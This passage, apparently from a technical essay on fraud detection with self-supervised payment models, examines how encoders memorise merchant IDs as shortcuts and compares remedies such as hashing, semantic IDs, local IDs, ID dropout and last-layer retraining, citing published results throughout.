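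In *Localized Shortcut Removal* (2022), a lens raised accuracy from 52.4% to 61.0% for networks trained on photos with an added watermark. On photos without an added shortcut, accuracy was 78.9% without the lens and 76.1% with it. The margins of error overlap, so the lens may not have reduced accuracy, but a drop of a few points is plausible.

A few labels can help engineers decide which information to keep. Tian and colleagues trained a network to transform the colours of photos so that their colour channels shared less information. The photos started in a colour format that already worked well, and the transformation lowered downstream accuracy from 86.6% to 84.3%. When they also used 5,000 labelled photos to preserve the information needed for classification, accuracy was 87.0%. A bank with 76 confirmed frauds could use them in the same way, although they might be too few to judge many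 features reliably.

Another answer is to remove the feature from the proxy task but teach it separately. TRIDENT-Seq does this for activity level, which can be a real sign of fraud. Matching the candidates makes activity less useful for the main task, so a separate loss trains the encoder to predict payment counts, amounts and dates over the customer's last 75, 150 and 300 payments. In the ablation with 10% of the labels, removing this loss reduced recall from 24.62% to 15.10%. But adding only this loss to the basic method raised recall from 14.37% to just 16.14%, so most of the benefit appeared when the loss that keeps embeddings apart was also present.

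A separate loss could train the encoder to predict how often a customer returns to the same merchant, or what share of their payments go to merchants they have used before. These features also work for new merchants. Predicting the merchant's ID instead would train the encoder to memorise merchants again.

Minderer and colleagues instead give the downstream classifier two embeddings of each image, one made with the lens and one without, so that no information is lost. Even when used alone, the embeddings made with the lens did better than the ordinary ones on all four tasks. With payments, however, keeping both embeddings could undo some of the protection, because the one made without the lens might still contain merchant identity, and a fraud classifier could learn to rely on it.

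The effect of removing shortcut features also depends on the downstream task. When Minderer and colleagues added the lens to SimCLR, accuracy on ImageNet fell at every lens strength, but the average score on 19 other tasks rose from 48.8 to 51.5. Most of the gain came from tasks with specialised images and tasks about scene structure, while the score on ordinary photos fell slightly. A bank that uses one encoder for several purposes could see similarly mixed results, so better fraud detection alone wouldn't justify the change.

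### The next shortcut

Removing one shortcut can make a model rely more on another. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, 2022) found this with image classifiers trained on photos with several misleading cues. In *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026), a network learned to identify birds partly from the background and partly from a watermark. Correcting for the watermark alone lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on the photos that test for reliance on the background.

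Relying on one shortcut can also reduce a network's reliance on another. *MiMu* (2025) reports that networks relied heavily on backgrounds and less on watermarks. When the training photos contained both, performance was often between the results for each shortcut alone, because the watermark partly replaced the background. Removing a weak shortcut could therefore make a network rely more on a worse one.

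If engineers hide only the merchant ID, a payments model may learn to recognise merchants by the name in the description instead. It could then score well when they relabel the IDs and still fail at new merchants. Cards and devices can also link two halves of a history, just as merchants do. Engineers should therefore treat fields that identify the same thing as a group and repeat the relabelling and single-field tests after each change.

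## How can a merchant be encoded so that a new one is still understood?

Engineers can go beyond hiding the merchant ID and replace it with an encoding that still carries information when the merchant is new. A new merchant's type of business and whether this customer has paid it before are especially useful for detecting fraud. Most encodings provide only one of these facts, so a payment model will probably need two encodings.

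| Encoding | Type of business | Whether the customer has been there before |
|---|---|---|
| One vector per ID, with a shared "unknown" row | No | No, because all unknown merchants look the same |
| Hashed ID | Misleading | Usually, because the code is the same each time |
| Category and description | Yes, if they are accurate | Only if the description singles out the merchant |
| Semantic ID, a short code built from the content | Yes, if the content is accurate | Only if similar merchants have different codes |
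| Local ID, the merchant's order of appearance in one history | No | Yes |

### Separate vectors and hashed IDs

If each merchant ID has its own vector, a new merchant gets an untrained or shared vector. If engineers hash the IDs, the new merchant gets a vector trained on other merchants.

Suppose a table has ten rows and the hash is the remainder after dividing the ID by 10. A petrol station with ID 417 uses row 7, and a hotel with ID 902 uses row 2. A new florist with ID 587 also gets row 7, so the model treats it as the petrol station. Engineers can make such collisions rarer by adding a second table and a second hash, such as the remainder after dividing by 7. The petrol station's code is then (7, 4), the hotel's (2, 6) and the florist's (7, 6). All three codes differ, but the florist's vector combines a row trained on the petrol station with a row trained on the hotel.

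Hashing remains popular because it keeps the table small however many merchants appear. NVIDIA's *Build Your Own Transaction Foundation Model for Financial Intelligence* hashes merchants in an example model trained on synthetic card payments. Adding the model's embeddings to ordinary payment features raised a fraud classifier's PR-AUC from 0.124 to 0.176 on later payments. The example includes no separate score for new merchants, so it doesn't show whether hashing helped or harmed predictions for them.

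### Categories and descriptions

The simplest alternative is to leave out the ID and describe the merchant by its attributes. *PANTHER* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) turns each WeChat Pay payment into a single token that combines the payment channel, an amount range, the merchant's category and its risk level. A new petrol station can therefore have the same token as an old one. About two million combinations are possible, so *PANTHER* keeps the 60,000 most common, which cover over 96% of past payments, and maps the rest to one "unknown" token.

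This encoding can't distinguish two petrol stations with the same attributes, so it can't show whether a customer has returned to the same one. The risk level also depends partly on a merchant's past reliability, and a new merchant has no track record. The full system raised fraud recall by 38.6% in live tests, but it included several other changes, so that figure doesn't isolate the encoding's effect.

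Descriptions contain more detail. Braithwaite and Udagawa explain how engineers at Nubank chose between two ways of using them. The first is to write out the whole payment as text, including the field names, and split it into word fragments as a language model does. This handles new merchants but uses many tokens per payment. Nubank chose the second, which keeps only the description as text and uses dedicated tokens for the sign of the amount, the amount range, the month, the day and the weekday.

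In NVIDIA's example, an ordinary text tokenizer needs about 39 tokens for each card payment, while NVIDIA's dedicated tokenizer needs about 12. The computation needed for attention, the operation that compares tokens with one another, grows with the square of the number of tokens, so attention over the same history would take about ten times as much computation with the text tokenizer. But NVIDIA saves some of those tokens by hashing the merchant, while Nubank keeps the words that could identify a new florist as a florist.

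### Vectors from a language model

A large language model has been trained on words, such as "florist", that may be missing from a small payment model's training data. In *Enhancing Foundation Models in Transaction Understanding with LLM-based Sentence Embeddings*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use this knowledge at Visa without running a language model for every payment. For each merchant, they write a short text that includes its name, location and category, give it to a language model, and save the vector from the model's last layer. These vectors become the starting values in the payment model's embedding table, and training then adjusts them.

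They do the same for category codes. Asking for a vector for code 5044 with no other information worked poorly, so they added the official description and a list of similar categories. The prompt in *TransactionGPT* also lists the kinds of merchant that belong to each category. A new category code could get a useful vector this way before anyone has made a payment under it.

Fan and colleagues trained a model on 20 months of payments and tested it on the last three months of a two-year period. The table shows how often the model correctly predicted the next merchant and category when it used vectors from the language model Llama3-8b.

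| Fields that start with language-model vectors | Next merchant | Next category |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.60% | 41.07% |
| Category | 9.60% | 41.32% |
| Merchant | 9.91% | 41.15% |
| Category and merchant | 9.94% | 41.68% |
| State and city | 9.47% | 41.46% |
| All of them | 9.79% | 41.55% |

Vectors for the state and city alone produced most of the improvement in predicting the merchant, even though they don't describe what the merchant sells. Part of the gain may come from initial values that are easier to train from. Engineers could test this by shuffling the vectors among merchants before training. If accuracy still rose, the meaning of the text would not be the reason.

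Fan and colleagues expect their method to help with unseen merchants but report no separate score for them. A new merchant could get a vector from the language model on its first day, but training has moved the older merchants' vectors away from their starting values. The new vector may therefore not fit well with the others. Freezing the vectors and training only the layers above them would avoid this problem, though it might reduce accuracy for known merchants.

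Text can also be missing or misleading. One merchant in Fan and colleagues' examples appears as "365 MARKET 888 432-3299", which looks like a shop's name and a phone number, but its category is fast food. A fraudster can also choose a respectable name or report a false category. A model that relies on text may then make a confident but wrong prediction about a merchant that the "unknown" row would have left neutral.

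### Codes built from content

Recommender systems often use semantic IDs, short codes that are similar for similar items. A content model first turns an item's text, images or video into a vector $z$. A procedure called residual quantisation then approximates this vector in steps, using a small list of vectors, or codebook, at each step:

$$
r_1 = z, \qquad c_l = \arg\min_k \lVert r_l - v^{(l)}_k \rVert, \qquad r_{l+1} = r_l - v^{(l)}_{c_l}
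$$

Here $v^{(l)}_k$ is entry $k$ of the codebook at step $l$, $c_l$ is the index of the nearest entry, and $r_l$ is what remains to be approximated.

Suppose the content vector is a single number, and a florist's is 7.3. The first codebook contains 0, 4 and 8. The nearest entry is 8, the third in the list, which leaves a remainder of −0.7. The second codebook contains −1, 0 and 1, and the entry nearest to the remainder is −1, the first in the list. The florist's semantic ID is therefore (3, 1). A new florist with a value of 7.1 gets the same ID, while a garden centre with a value of 8.9 gets (3, 3), which shares the first part.

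Meta uses such codes for ads, half of which disappear within six days and are replaced by as many new ones. *Enhancing Embedding Representation Stability in Recommendation Systems with Semantic ID* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses three codes per ad. The first code might mean food, the first two together might mean pizza, and all three might mean pizza ads in English. The model learns a vector for each of these levels and adds the vectors up, so a new pizza ad benefits from what the model has learned about earlier ones.

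They compared three encodings in a simplified version of Meta's model. The table gives the prediction error relative to always predicting the average response rate, so lower is better.

| Encoding of the ad | Most-shown ads | New ads | All ads |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vector per ad | 0.80101 | 0.83453 | 0.82645 |
| Hashed ID | 0.80105 | 0.83524 | 0.82663 |
| Semantic ID | 0.80108 | 0.83180 | 0.82621 |

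Semantic IDs reduced the error on new ads by 0.33% compared with untrained vectors and by 0.41% compared with hashing. These differences are small, probably because all three versions also received many other features, but Meta considers an improvement of 0.02% significant for its ad ranking. Hashing did slightly worse on new ads than untrained vectors, which fits with the damage that relabelling caused to hashed models at Ant International.

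Singh, Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Better Generalization with Semantic IDs*, found that replacing hashed video IDs with content vectors lowered the overall quality of YouTube's rankings. They suggest that the ranking model depended on storing facts about particular videos in its embedding table. Making the model up to twice as deep reversed the loss, but also increased the compute needed to run it. Semantic IDs, which are codes that approximate the content vectors, improved results for new videos without lowering overall quality, provided that the team merged codes that often occurred together into larger units.

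### Predicting the code of a new item

According to *IDs That Mean Something* (2026), engineers use semantic IDs both as inputs to ranking models and as outputs that a model generates to recommend an item. Meta and YouTube use them as inputs in the experiments above. Results for new items are much worse when a model has to generate the semantic ID.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducibility Study of Cold-Start Recommendation in Generative Recommenders*, compared several models on toys sold by Amazon. The table shows how often the right toy was among ten recommendations.

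| What the model generates | Known toys | New toys |
|---|---|---|
| A random ID | 5.22% | 0.00% |
| The title | 4.16% | 3.12% |
| A semantic ID, with a model called TIGER | 6.52% | 0.34% |

Only 48 toys were new, but the ranking was the same for new items in datasets of short videos and computer games. Titles were best for new items and worst for known toys, perhaps because many titles contain similar words.

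Semantic IDs fail here because the model generates one code at a time and can only follow sequences that belong to an existing item. In one setup, it had 256 options for the first code, about 35 for the second and 1.28 on average for the third. If the model starts with a code that was common in training, it can rarely reach the new item. Zhang and colleagues reduced each codebook to 32 entries, which doubled the success rate on new toys to 0.68% but lowered it on known toys to 6.01%.

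*Can Generative Recommendation Reach Cold Items?* (Peng, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested TIGER on items that first appeared after the training period. On data from the cosmetics retailer Sephora, TIGER's top 20 recommendations included a correct item in 34% of cases with known items and in none with new ones. Across the paper's datasets, the rare successes with new items were mostly for those whose codes and opening combinations of codes had both occurred in training.

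Better codes can help a model handle new items. Many systems add an arbitrary last number to tell apart items with the same semantic ID, and a model can't predict that number for a new item. *Purely Semantic Indexing for LLM-based Generative Recommendation and Retrieval* (2025) reports better results on unseen items without that number. *Rethinking Semantic ID Construction for Generative Recommendation* (2026) replaces learned codebooks with a fixed formula that gives similar texts similar codes, and reports that this beats TIGER on held-out items.

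For payments, semantic IDs therefore look more promising as an input to a fraud detector than as the target in next-merchant prediction. They also have to be built from descriptive content. Merchants usually have at least a name and a category, but card numbers and device IDs have neither.

### Hiding the ID at random

Engineers can also keep the merchant ID but hide it from the model in a random share of training examples. This technique, called ID dropout, makes the model learn from the other fields too.

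In the earlier example with 20 categories, behaviour adds nothing while the ID is visible. Suppose engineers hide the ID 20% of the time. A model that ignores behaviour then has an average uncertainty of 0.2 × 4.3, or about 0.86 bits, while one that also uses behaviour has 0.2 × 2.3, or about 0.46 bits. Training therefore favours learning about behaviour, and the model can still use the ID the rest of the time. As with joint masking, engineers also have to hide the description if it names the merchant.

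Volkovs, Yu and Poutanen (2017), in *DropoutNet*, introduced this method for recommending items. Their network receives vectors $u$ and $v$, which an earlier recommender learned from a user's and an item's past interactions, along with descriptive features $a_u$ and $a_v$. It must reproduce the earlier recommender's score, $u^\top v$. With all the inputs visible, the network can do this perfectly by copying $u$ and $v$ and ignoring the descriptions. For a random share of items, the team therefore sets $v$ to zero, so that the loss becomes

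$$
\left(u^\top v - f(u, a_u)^\top g(0, a_v)\right)^2
$$

where $f$ and $g$ are the parts of the network that process the user and the item. The network now has to estimate the score from the item's description. In other training examples, the team replaces $v$ with the average vector of the users who chose the item, which prepares the network for items that have just begun to attract users. Volkovs and colleagues report much better recommendations for new items than earlier methods gave, and similar accuracy for known ones.

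*A Survey on Dropout Methods and Experimental Verification in Recommendation* (2022) describes two later models that extend the method. One replaces hidden vectors with random ones. The other also hides descriptive features so that it can work when they are missing, which would suit payments with blank descriptions.

In *PinFM*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) used ID dropout to repair a Pinterest model pretrained on item IDs with InfoNCE. During fine-tuning, they replaced the ID of the item under consideration with a random one 10% of the time. For recently created items, they also randomly dropped parts of the pretrained model's output. Engagement with new items rose by 20%, but the team credits this to changes in the input sequence, including added item features, so the contribution of dropout is unclear.

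ID dropout works only if new merchants are encoded the same way as hidden ones were in training. If training replaces hidden IDs with "unknown", the software must also give new merchants the "unknown" value when the model is in use. If it hashes them instead, the model will receive another merchant's code and may rely on it.

### Local IDs

Zhao and colleagues take a different approach in ID2Pattern, which discards the ID's value and keeps only the pattern of repetition. Their encoding numbers each customer's merchants in order of first appearance. If $x_i$ is the merchant in payment $i$, the local ID is

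$$
\ell_i = \left|\{x_1, \dots, x_{p_i}\}\right|, \qquad p_i = \min\{j : x_j = x_i\}
$$

Here $p_i$ is the position where the merchant first appears, and $\ell_i$ is the number of different merchants up to that point. Three more numbers record whether this is the merchant's first appearance, how often it has occurred so far, and how many events ago it last occurred (0 if it is new). For a customer who pays merchants A, B, A, C and A, the encoding is:

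| | Payment 1 | Payment 2 | Payment 3 | Payment 4 | Payment 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merchant | A | B | A | C | A |
| Local ID | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| First appearance | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Occurrences so far | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Events since last seen | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

If A, B and C are renamed Q, R and S, the history becomes Q, R, Q, S, Q, but its local IDs are still 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, and the other three rows also stay the same. Because a one-to-one renaming never changes which payments share a merchant, ID2Pattern's scores in the relabelling test had to stay the same, whatever the model had learned.

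Local IDs also save memory, because the model needs at most one for each payment in the longest history. They were faster to compute than hashes on every dataset tested.

### Learning patterns of repetition

ID2Pattern then learns common patterns of repetition without labels. It encodes each history over three windows: the last 7 events, the last 30, and the full history up to a maximum length. The same merchant can be encoded differently in each window. In the example above, the fifth payment is A's third occurrence in the full history, but its first in a window that contains only the last two payments.

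Pretraining is a form of masked prediction. Engineers hide the local encoding of one or more identity fields in the current payment, and the model predicts whether each hidden value is new, how often it has occurred and how long ago it last appeared. On the card data, for instance, the model may have to infer whether the merchant is new from whether the city is new. The model can't memorise merchant IDs because it never receives them.

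The encoder produces a vector for each window, and the model replaces it with the nearest of 64 learned vectors in a pattern codebook. The fraud detector receives the three resulting pattern tokens along with the customer's payments, whose identity fields also use local IDs. Fine-tuning on fraud labels then adjusts the whole model.

Some of the patterns are easy to interpret. In one from CCT, a city is rare in the customer's full history but accounts for 30% of the last 30 payments and 57% of the last 7, and the customer then pays a merchant for the first time. The fraud rate for such payments was 222 times the average, or roughly 27%.

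### Which parts help

Zhao and colleagues changed one part of ID2Pattern at a time and measured PR-AUC on CCT and on IBM AML, a synthetic money-laundering dataset.

| Version | CCT | IBM AML |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.0607 | 0.2761 |
| Hashed IDs instead of local encoding | 0.0338 | 0.2018 |
| Local ID without the other three numbers | 0.0600 | 0.2695 |
| No pattern tokens | 0.0418 | 0.1880 |
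| Only the longest window | 0.0526 | 0.2263 |
| No pretraining | 0.0451 | 0.2351 |

Hashing lowered the score on CCT by 44%. Removing the three extra numbers made little difference, as expected, since a model can work them out from the sequence of local IDs. The pattern tokens mattered more, and removing them on IBM AML hurt performance more than hashing did. At Ant International, they increased the gain over the production model without identity fields from 7.0% to 22.6%, measured by recall within the top-scoring 1%.

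The advantage over models with no merchant information is less certain. BERT4Rec, which received no merchant names or cities, scored 0.0562 on CCT, only slightly below the full method. Adding ID2Pattern helped in 15 of the 16 combinations of network and dataset tested, but the benefit varied with the type of network. On CCT, it doubled the PR-AUC of a plain Transformer but lowered that of an LSTM, an older kind of sequence model, by 16%.

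Because local IDs mean the same thing everywhere, engineers can pretrain the pattern encoder on one company's data and use it on another's. Zhao and colleagues tested this on three shopping datasets by pretraining on two, then fine-tuning and testing on the third. The scores are again PR-AUC.

| Pretraining data | Taobao | RetailRocket | Synerise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2608 | 0.8011 | 0.4561 |
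| The target dataset | 0.2686 | 0.8283 | 0.4776 |
| The other two datasets | 0.2698 | 0.8313 | 0.4836 |

Pretraining on other shops' data worked about as well as pretraining on the target shop's own data. On Taobao and RetailRocket, the differences between the last two rows are no larger than the variation between training runs. The gain on Synerise is somewhat larger than that variation, but each score averages only three runs, so the gain is weak evidence that outside data is better. Fine-tuning used labels from the target dataset, and the experiment didn't test transfer between banks or countries.

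### What local IDs leave out

Local IDs discard everything the model could have learned about a particular merchant from other customers. Merchant 417 may be merchant 2 in one customer's history and merchant 9 in another's, so the model can't learn that merchant 417 has had a lot of fraud. Zhao and colleagues leave known fraudulent identities to separate blocklists, but a blocklist doesn't replace the milder information that a merchant ID can carry, such as a fraud rate slightly above average.

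The encoding is also of little use for a customer's first payment, when every identifier is new. If the software cuts off long histories, a merchant that a customer last used years ago will look new too. Local IDs contain no information about what a merchant sells, so engineers should combine them with the category, the description or a semantic ID. This doesn't require bringing back the merchant ID, although a description that names the merchant may still let the model memorise that merchant.

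Identical encodings guarantee identical predictions only if customers behave in the same way. Suppose first visits to a merchant make up 10% of legitimate payments in a bank's home market and 40% in a holiday resort. A rule that flags every first visit would raise 100 false alarms per 1,000 legitimate payments at home and 400 in the resort. The relabelling test leaves customers' behaviour unchanged, so even a model that passes it perfectly still needs testing on payments to actually new merchants.

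## Can a shortcut be repaired after pretraining, and when is it worth keeping?

A bank may find out only after pretraining that its encoder relies on merchant IDs. Whether it has to repeat the pretraining depends on what else the encoder learned. If the embeddings also contain information about customers' habits, and the fraud classifier gives merchant identity too much weight, the bank can retrain only the classifier. If customers with different habits get the same embedding, no classifier that uses it can tell them apart. Researchers disagree about which case is more common. They also disagree about whether to remove such features at all, because a merchant's record can be real evidence of fraud.

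### Retraining the final layer

A network that relies on a shortcut has often learned the useful features too, according to Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They trained a network to tell land birds from water birds in photos where the background matched the bird 95% of the time. Its accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background (worst-group accuracy) was 73.8%. This rose to 93.7% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on grey backgrounds. The same change raised the worst-group accuracy of a network trained only on matching photos from 38.4% to 94%.

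The repair keeps the encoder and replaces the final layer with one trained on a small dataset in which every combination is equally common. The averages below weight each combination by how common it was in the original training data.

| Task | Shortcut | Worst group, before → after | Average, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land or water bird | Background | 74.9% → 92.9% | 98.1% → 94.2% |
| Blond hair or not | Gender | 46.9% → 88.3% | 95.3% → 91.3% |
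| How two sentences relate | Negation words | 65.9% → 74.7% | 82.8% → 82.1% |
| Toxic comment or not | Mentions of gender, race or religion | 55.6% → 70.1% | 92.1% → 87.2% |

In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) asked whether special training methods produce better features or only a better final layer. On the bird photos, ordinary training reached 68.8% accuracy on the worst group, and a method that minimises that group's loss reached 90.6%. After the team retrained each model's final layer, the scores were 91.1% and 90% respectively. Most of the special method's advantage had therefore come from how the final layer weighted the features.

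A final layer can overweight a feature just because that feature varies a lot. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, show this for linear classifiers trained with a penalty on large weights. The penalty is proportional to

$$
\sum_k \frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k}
$$

where $\lambda_k$ is the variance of the embeddings along direction $k$, and $v_k$ is how strongly the classifier uses that direction. If merchant identity has a variance of 25 and a spending habit has a variance of 1, using the habit equally strongly costs 25 times as much. Whitening rescales the embeddings so that every direction has a variance of 1, which removes this advantage.

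Whitening raised worst-group accuracy on the bird photos by 13.5 points without requiring the team to identify the shortcut first. It made no significant difference on the sentence-pair task, perhaps because negation words don't dominate the variance there and are sometimes needed for the right answer. A payment team could try whitening with little effort, but it would also reduce the weight of any useful feature that varies a lot.

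### When the encoder is missing the feature

Retraining the final layer works less well for encoders that learn from scratch without labels. In *Views Can Be Deceiving*, Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) pretrained encoders with SimSiam, which trains them to give two altered copies of an image similar embeddings without using negatives. They then trained a final layer on balanced data, so the shortcut no longer helped predict the label. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

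| Dataset | SimSiam from scratch | Labels from scratch | SimSiam pretrained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hair colour | 77.5% | 81.7% | 84.4% |
| Coloured digits | 80.7% | 94.9% | 86.4% |
| Cats and dogs, indoors or outdoors | 42.3% | 83.5% | 69.5% |
| Land and water birds | 48.3% | 41.1% | 79.3% |

On cats and dogs, a linear classifier using the SimSiam encoder's features averaged only 55.8% accuracy, where guessing would give about 50%. The features therefore contained hardly any information about the animal that a linear classifier could use, which is a more basic problem than a preference for backgrounds. The photos did contain that information, since the network trained on labels learned it from the same photos.

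On the bird photos, by contrast, both encoders trained from scratch did badly, which suggests that the dataset's 4,795 training images were too few. Kirichenko and colleagues started their bird network from weights trained on ImageNet, and the SimSiam encoder also did far better with ImageNet pretraining. This difference in starting weights may explain much of the apparent conflict between the two papers.

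Hamidieh and colleagues also tried balancing the pretraining data, with mixed results. Repeating examples from the rarer groups raised worst-group accuracy on hair colour by 4.1 points but lowered it by 19.4 points on small photos with coloured lines. They had more success changing the pretraining method. They passed one copy of each image through the normal encoder and the other through a version with the smallest weights in its later layers set to zero, and trained the model to make the two embeddings match. Averaged over the five best settings, this raised the score on cats and dogs from 42.3% to 60.3% but lowered it on coloured digits from 80.7% to 77.2%.

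Kirichenko and colleagues found a limit to their method using images that, like those of Shah and colleagues, joined a simple digit to a harder picture. When the digit gave the right answer in 99% of the training images, a new final layer could recover the harder feature almost as well as a network trained on that feature alone. Recovery was poor only when the digit was right in every training image and the other feature was much harder to learn, as with photos of cars and trucks.

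Predicting a hidden category from a visible merchant ID comes close to this worst case. Matching two halves of a customer's history is more promising, because merchant IDs can't link the halves if the customer has changed shops. These comparisons are only suggestive, because Kirichenko and colleagues trained their networks on labels.

Engineers can test whether the encoder learned the habits by retraining only the final layer. In the earlier two-by-two example, the model with merchant IDs caught 31% of fraud at held-out merchants, and the model pretrained without them caught 45%. Engineers would keep the first model's encoder, train a new classifier on labelled payments from one group of held-out merchants, and test it on another group. If recall rises to about 45%, the encoder had learned the habits and the old classifier had underweighted them. If it stays near 31%, the habits are probably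 missing, although engineers should also try a larger classifier in case a linear one can't extract them. If they are missing, the bank would have to change the proxy task and either continue pretraining or start again.

### Do self-supervised models rely less on shortcuts?

Some evidence suggests self-supervised training protects against shortcuts better than training on labels. *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features* (Palepu and Beam, 2022) compared two networks of the same design on chest X-rays. One learned to predict five medical findings from labels, and the other learned to match each X-ray with its radiology report. Palepu and Beam stamped symbols on 90% of the training images, using a different symbol for each finding. The symbols matched the patient's actual findings on 90% of the stamped images.

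They then fine-tuned both networks on a small set of X-rays without symbols. The scores are ROC-AUC, where 0.5 is chance.

| Test images | Trained on labels | Trained on reports |
|---|---|---|
| No symbols | 0.814 | 0.804 |
| Symbol on every image with the finding | 0.992 | 0.897 |
| Symbol on every image without the finding | 0.012 | 0.648 |

The network trained on labels ranked almost every pair of images wrongly when the symbols were misleading. The network pretrained on reports had also learned the shortcut, and scored only 0.165 on the misleading images before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning removed much of the shortcut's effect, but the repair was incomplete, since a version pretrained on reports without any symbols scored 0.819.

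The comparison favours the network trained on reports in two ways. It received a new final layer for fine-tuning, while the other network kept the layer already trained with the symbols. The new images contained no symbols, so fine-tuning on them would do little to reduce the old layer's reliance on symbols. The symbols also encoded exactly the five labels that the supervised network had to predict, whereas the reports contained other information. Palepu and Beam offer this second point as an explanation of their result, and it suggests that the advantage depends on the training task.

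Results on real X-rays are less clear. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) tested an encoder pretrained on medical images and text. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, so a model can detect the drain instead of the condition. A classifier using the frozen encoder scored 0.840 on images with drains and 0.812 on those without. An earlier label-trained network they cite had a much larger gap, scoring 0.940 and 0.770. But the two studies used different drain labels, and Pedersen and colleagues' labels were unreliable. Three of the five images they inspected had a drain but were labelled as having none.

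Self-supervision can also increase a model's reliance on shortcuts. In tests by Kauffmann and colleagues, the logo on truck photos misled CLIP more than it misled a network trained on labels. In payments, both fraud labels and matching tasks can teach a model to rely on merchant IDs, so neither kind of training prevents the problem by default.

### Separating or removing the shortcut

Feature disentanglement tries to put the useful information and the shortcut in separate parts of the embedding. Müller and Berens compared several versions in their 2026 benchmark. In their chest X-ray task, one part, $z_1$, has to predict fluid around the lungs, and the other, $z_2$, has to predict the patient's sex. Training minimises

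$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{tasks}} + \lambda D(z_1, z_2)
$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{tasks}}$ is the average prediction loss, $D$ measures how much the two parts depend on each other, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Sex and fluid agreed in 95% of the training images, and the researchers reversed this relationship in one of the tests.

| Method | ROC-AUC with the relationship reversed | Accuracy of reading sex from $z_1$ |
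|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 46% | 85% |
| Rebalanced data | 84% | 67% |
| Distance correlation penalty | 49% | 76% |
| Distance correlation penalty and rebalanced data | 85% | 54% |
| Mutual information penalty | 85% | 52% |

Rebalancing alone gave almost the best classification score but left much more information about sex in $z_1$, which a later classifier could use again. The mutual information penalty removed this information without rebalancing, but training took 52 minutes, compared with 3 minutes for distance correlation with rebalancing.

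The experiment is evidence about preventing a shortcut, not repairing one, because the researchers trained every network from scratch on labeled data and gave it the patient's sex. Merchant identity would also be harder to separate than a feature with two values, because a payment encoder might have to remove information about millions of merchants while keeping their types of business.

Trying to remove a shortcut from a finished encoder can do more harm than leaving it in. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (Mertia, Bhutra et al., 2026) tested this on car photos in which both the background and a nearby object usually matched the type of car. A linear classifier on unaltered CLIP embeddings scored 38.7% on the worst group. PRISM, a method that asks a language model to suggest likely shortcuts and then removes them from the embeddings, lowered this to 3.2%. PRISM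 reached only 17.7% even when the researchers gave it the correct shortcuts.

They think the two shortcuts overlap in the embedding. The directions that represent them have a cosine similarity of 0.58, so removing one leaves about 81% of the other's length (√(1 − 0.58²)). The classifier can then rely more on what is left. Removing both may also delete information about the car. Merchant, city and category probably overlap in payment embeddings too.

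Mertia and colleagues suggest looking for pairs of images that have different labels but very similar embeddings. Among all such cross-class pairs, 18.1% shared a background or object, compared with 94.8% of the 986 most similar pairs. Their method learns a linear transformation that pushes these pairs apart. Engineers could similarly pair fraudulent payments with legitimate ones that have nearly identical embeddings and count how many pairs share a merchant.

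The number of labels also affects which repair to choose. On the skin lesion images that Ahsan and colleagues used to test sparse autoencoders, retraining the final layer with 25 labelled images per group lowered one network's worst-group accuracy from 33.5% to 20.6%, while retraining with 200 per group raised it to 73.0%. On bird photos with an older network, the same retraining with 25 images per group reached 58.4%, well above the autoencoder method's result. A bank with only a few confirmed frauds at new merchants should therefore check any repair on separate data before using it.

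*Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) reports that repairing the final layer and improving the encoder are complementary when the encoder was trained with the penalty on large outputs that Pezeshki and colleagues proposed.

### When a merchant's record is evidence

Removing merchant identity could make a fraud detector worse. If 40 of a merchant's last 1,000 payments were fraudulent, its fraud rate is 4%, about 33 times the 0.12% average in the synthetic card data. A bank would be unwise to ignore that rate when it scores the merchant's next payment. Merchant and location fields helped CARTA raise PR-AUC from 0.022 to 0.508 on familiar merchants. The repairs by Kirichenko and colleagues had a similar drawback, lowering average accuracy on all four tasks when the test data resembled the training data.

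*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2020) gives a theoretical reason to keep some memorised details. Real data often contain many rare groups, each with only one or two training examples. The training data don't always show whether such an example is a mistake or the only evidence about a group that will appear again. If rare groups make up a large enough share of the data, a model has to memorise their examples to get close to the best possible accuracy.

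Suppose a training set of a million payments includes 50,000 merchants with one payment each, and each of these merchants will receive about one in every million future payments. Together they will account for about 5% of future payments. A model that memorises nothing about these merchants has to use general patterns for all of those payments.

The argument assumes that future data come from the same distribution as the training data, so it supports memorising merchants only if they will appear again. Even then, the encoder doesn't have to memorise them, because a bank can store merchants' records in a separate table.

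In *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, Eastwood, Singh and colleagues (2023) propose using unstable features once there is a way to check them in the new setting. They first train a model on stable features, whose relationship with the answer is the same in every setting. In a new setting without labels, they use this model's predictions as rough labels to train a second model, which learns how the unstable features relate to the answer there. They then combine the two models' predictions.

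In a new country, a behaviour-based model could score payments before any chargebacks arrive. If many payments at one merchant get high scores, the bank could treat that merchant as risky. The method's guarantee holds only if the two kinds of feature are independent once the true answer is known, and payments can break this condition. In the holiday resort, for example, a model that treats first visits as suspicious could give honest merchants a bad record. The bank should correct these records as chargebacks and customer reports arrive.

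### The break-even share

Whether merchant IDs are worth using everywhere depends on how much fraud happens at new merchants. In the invented two-by-two example, the ID raises recall by 12 points at known merchants, to 60%, and lowers it by 14 points at novel ones, to 31%. If $g$ is the gain, $\ell$ is the loss and $q$ is the share of frauds at novel merchants, the expected change in recall is

$$
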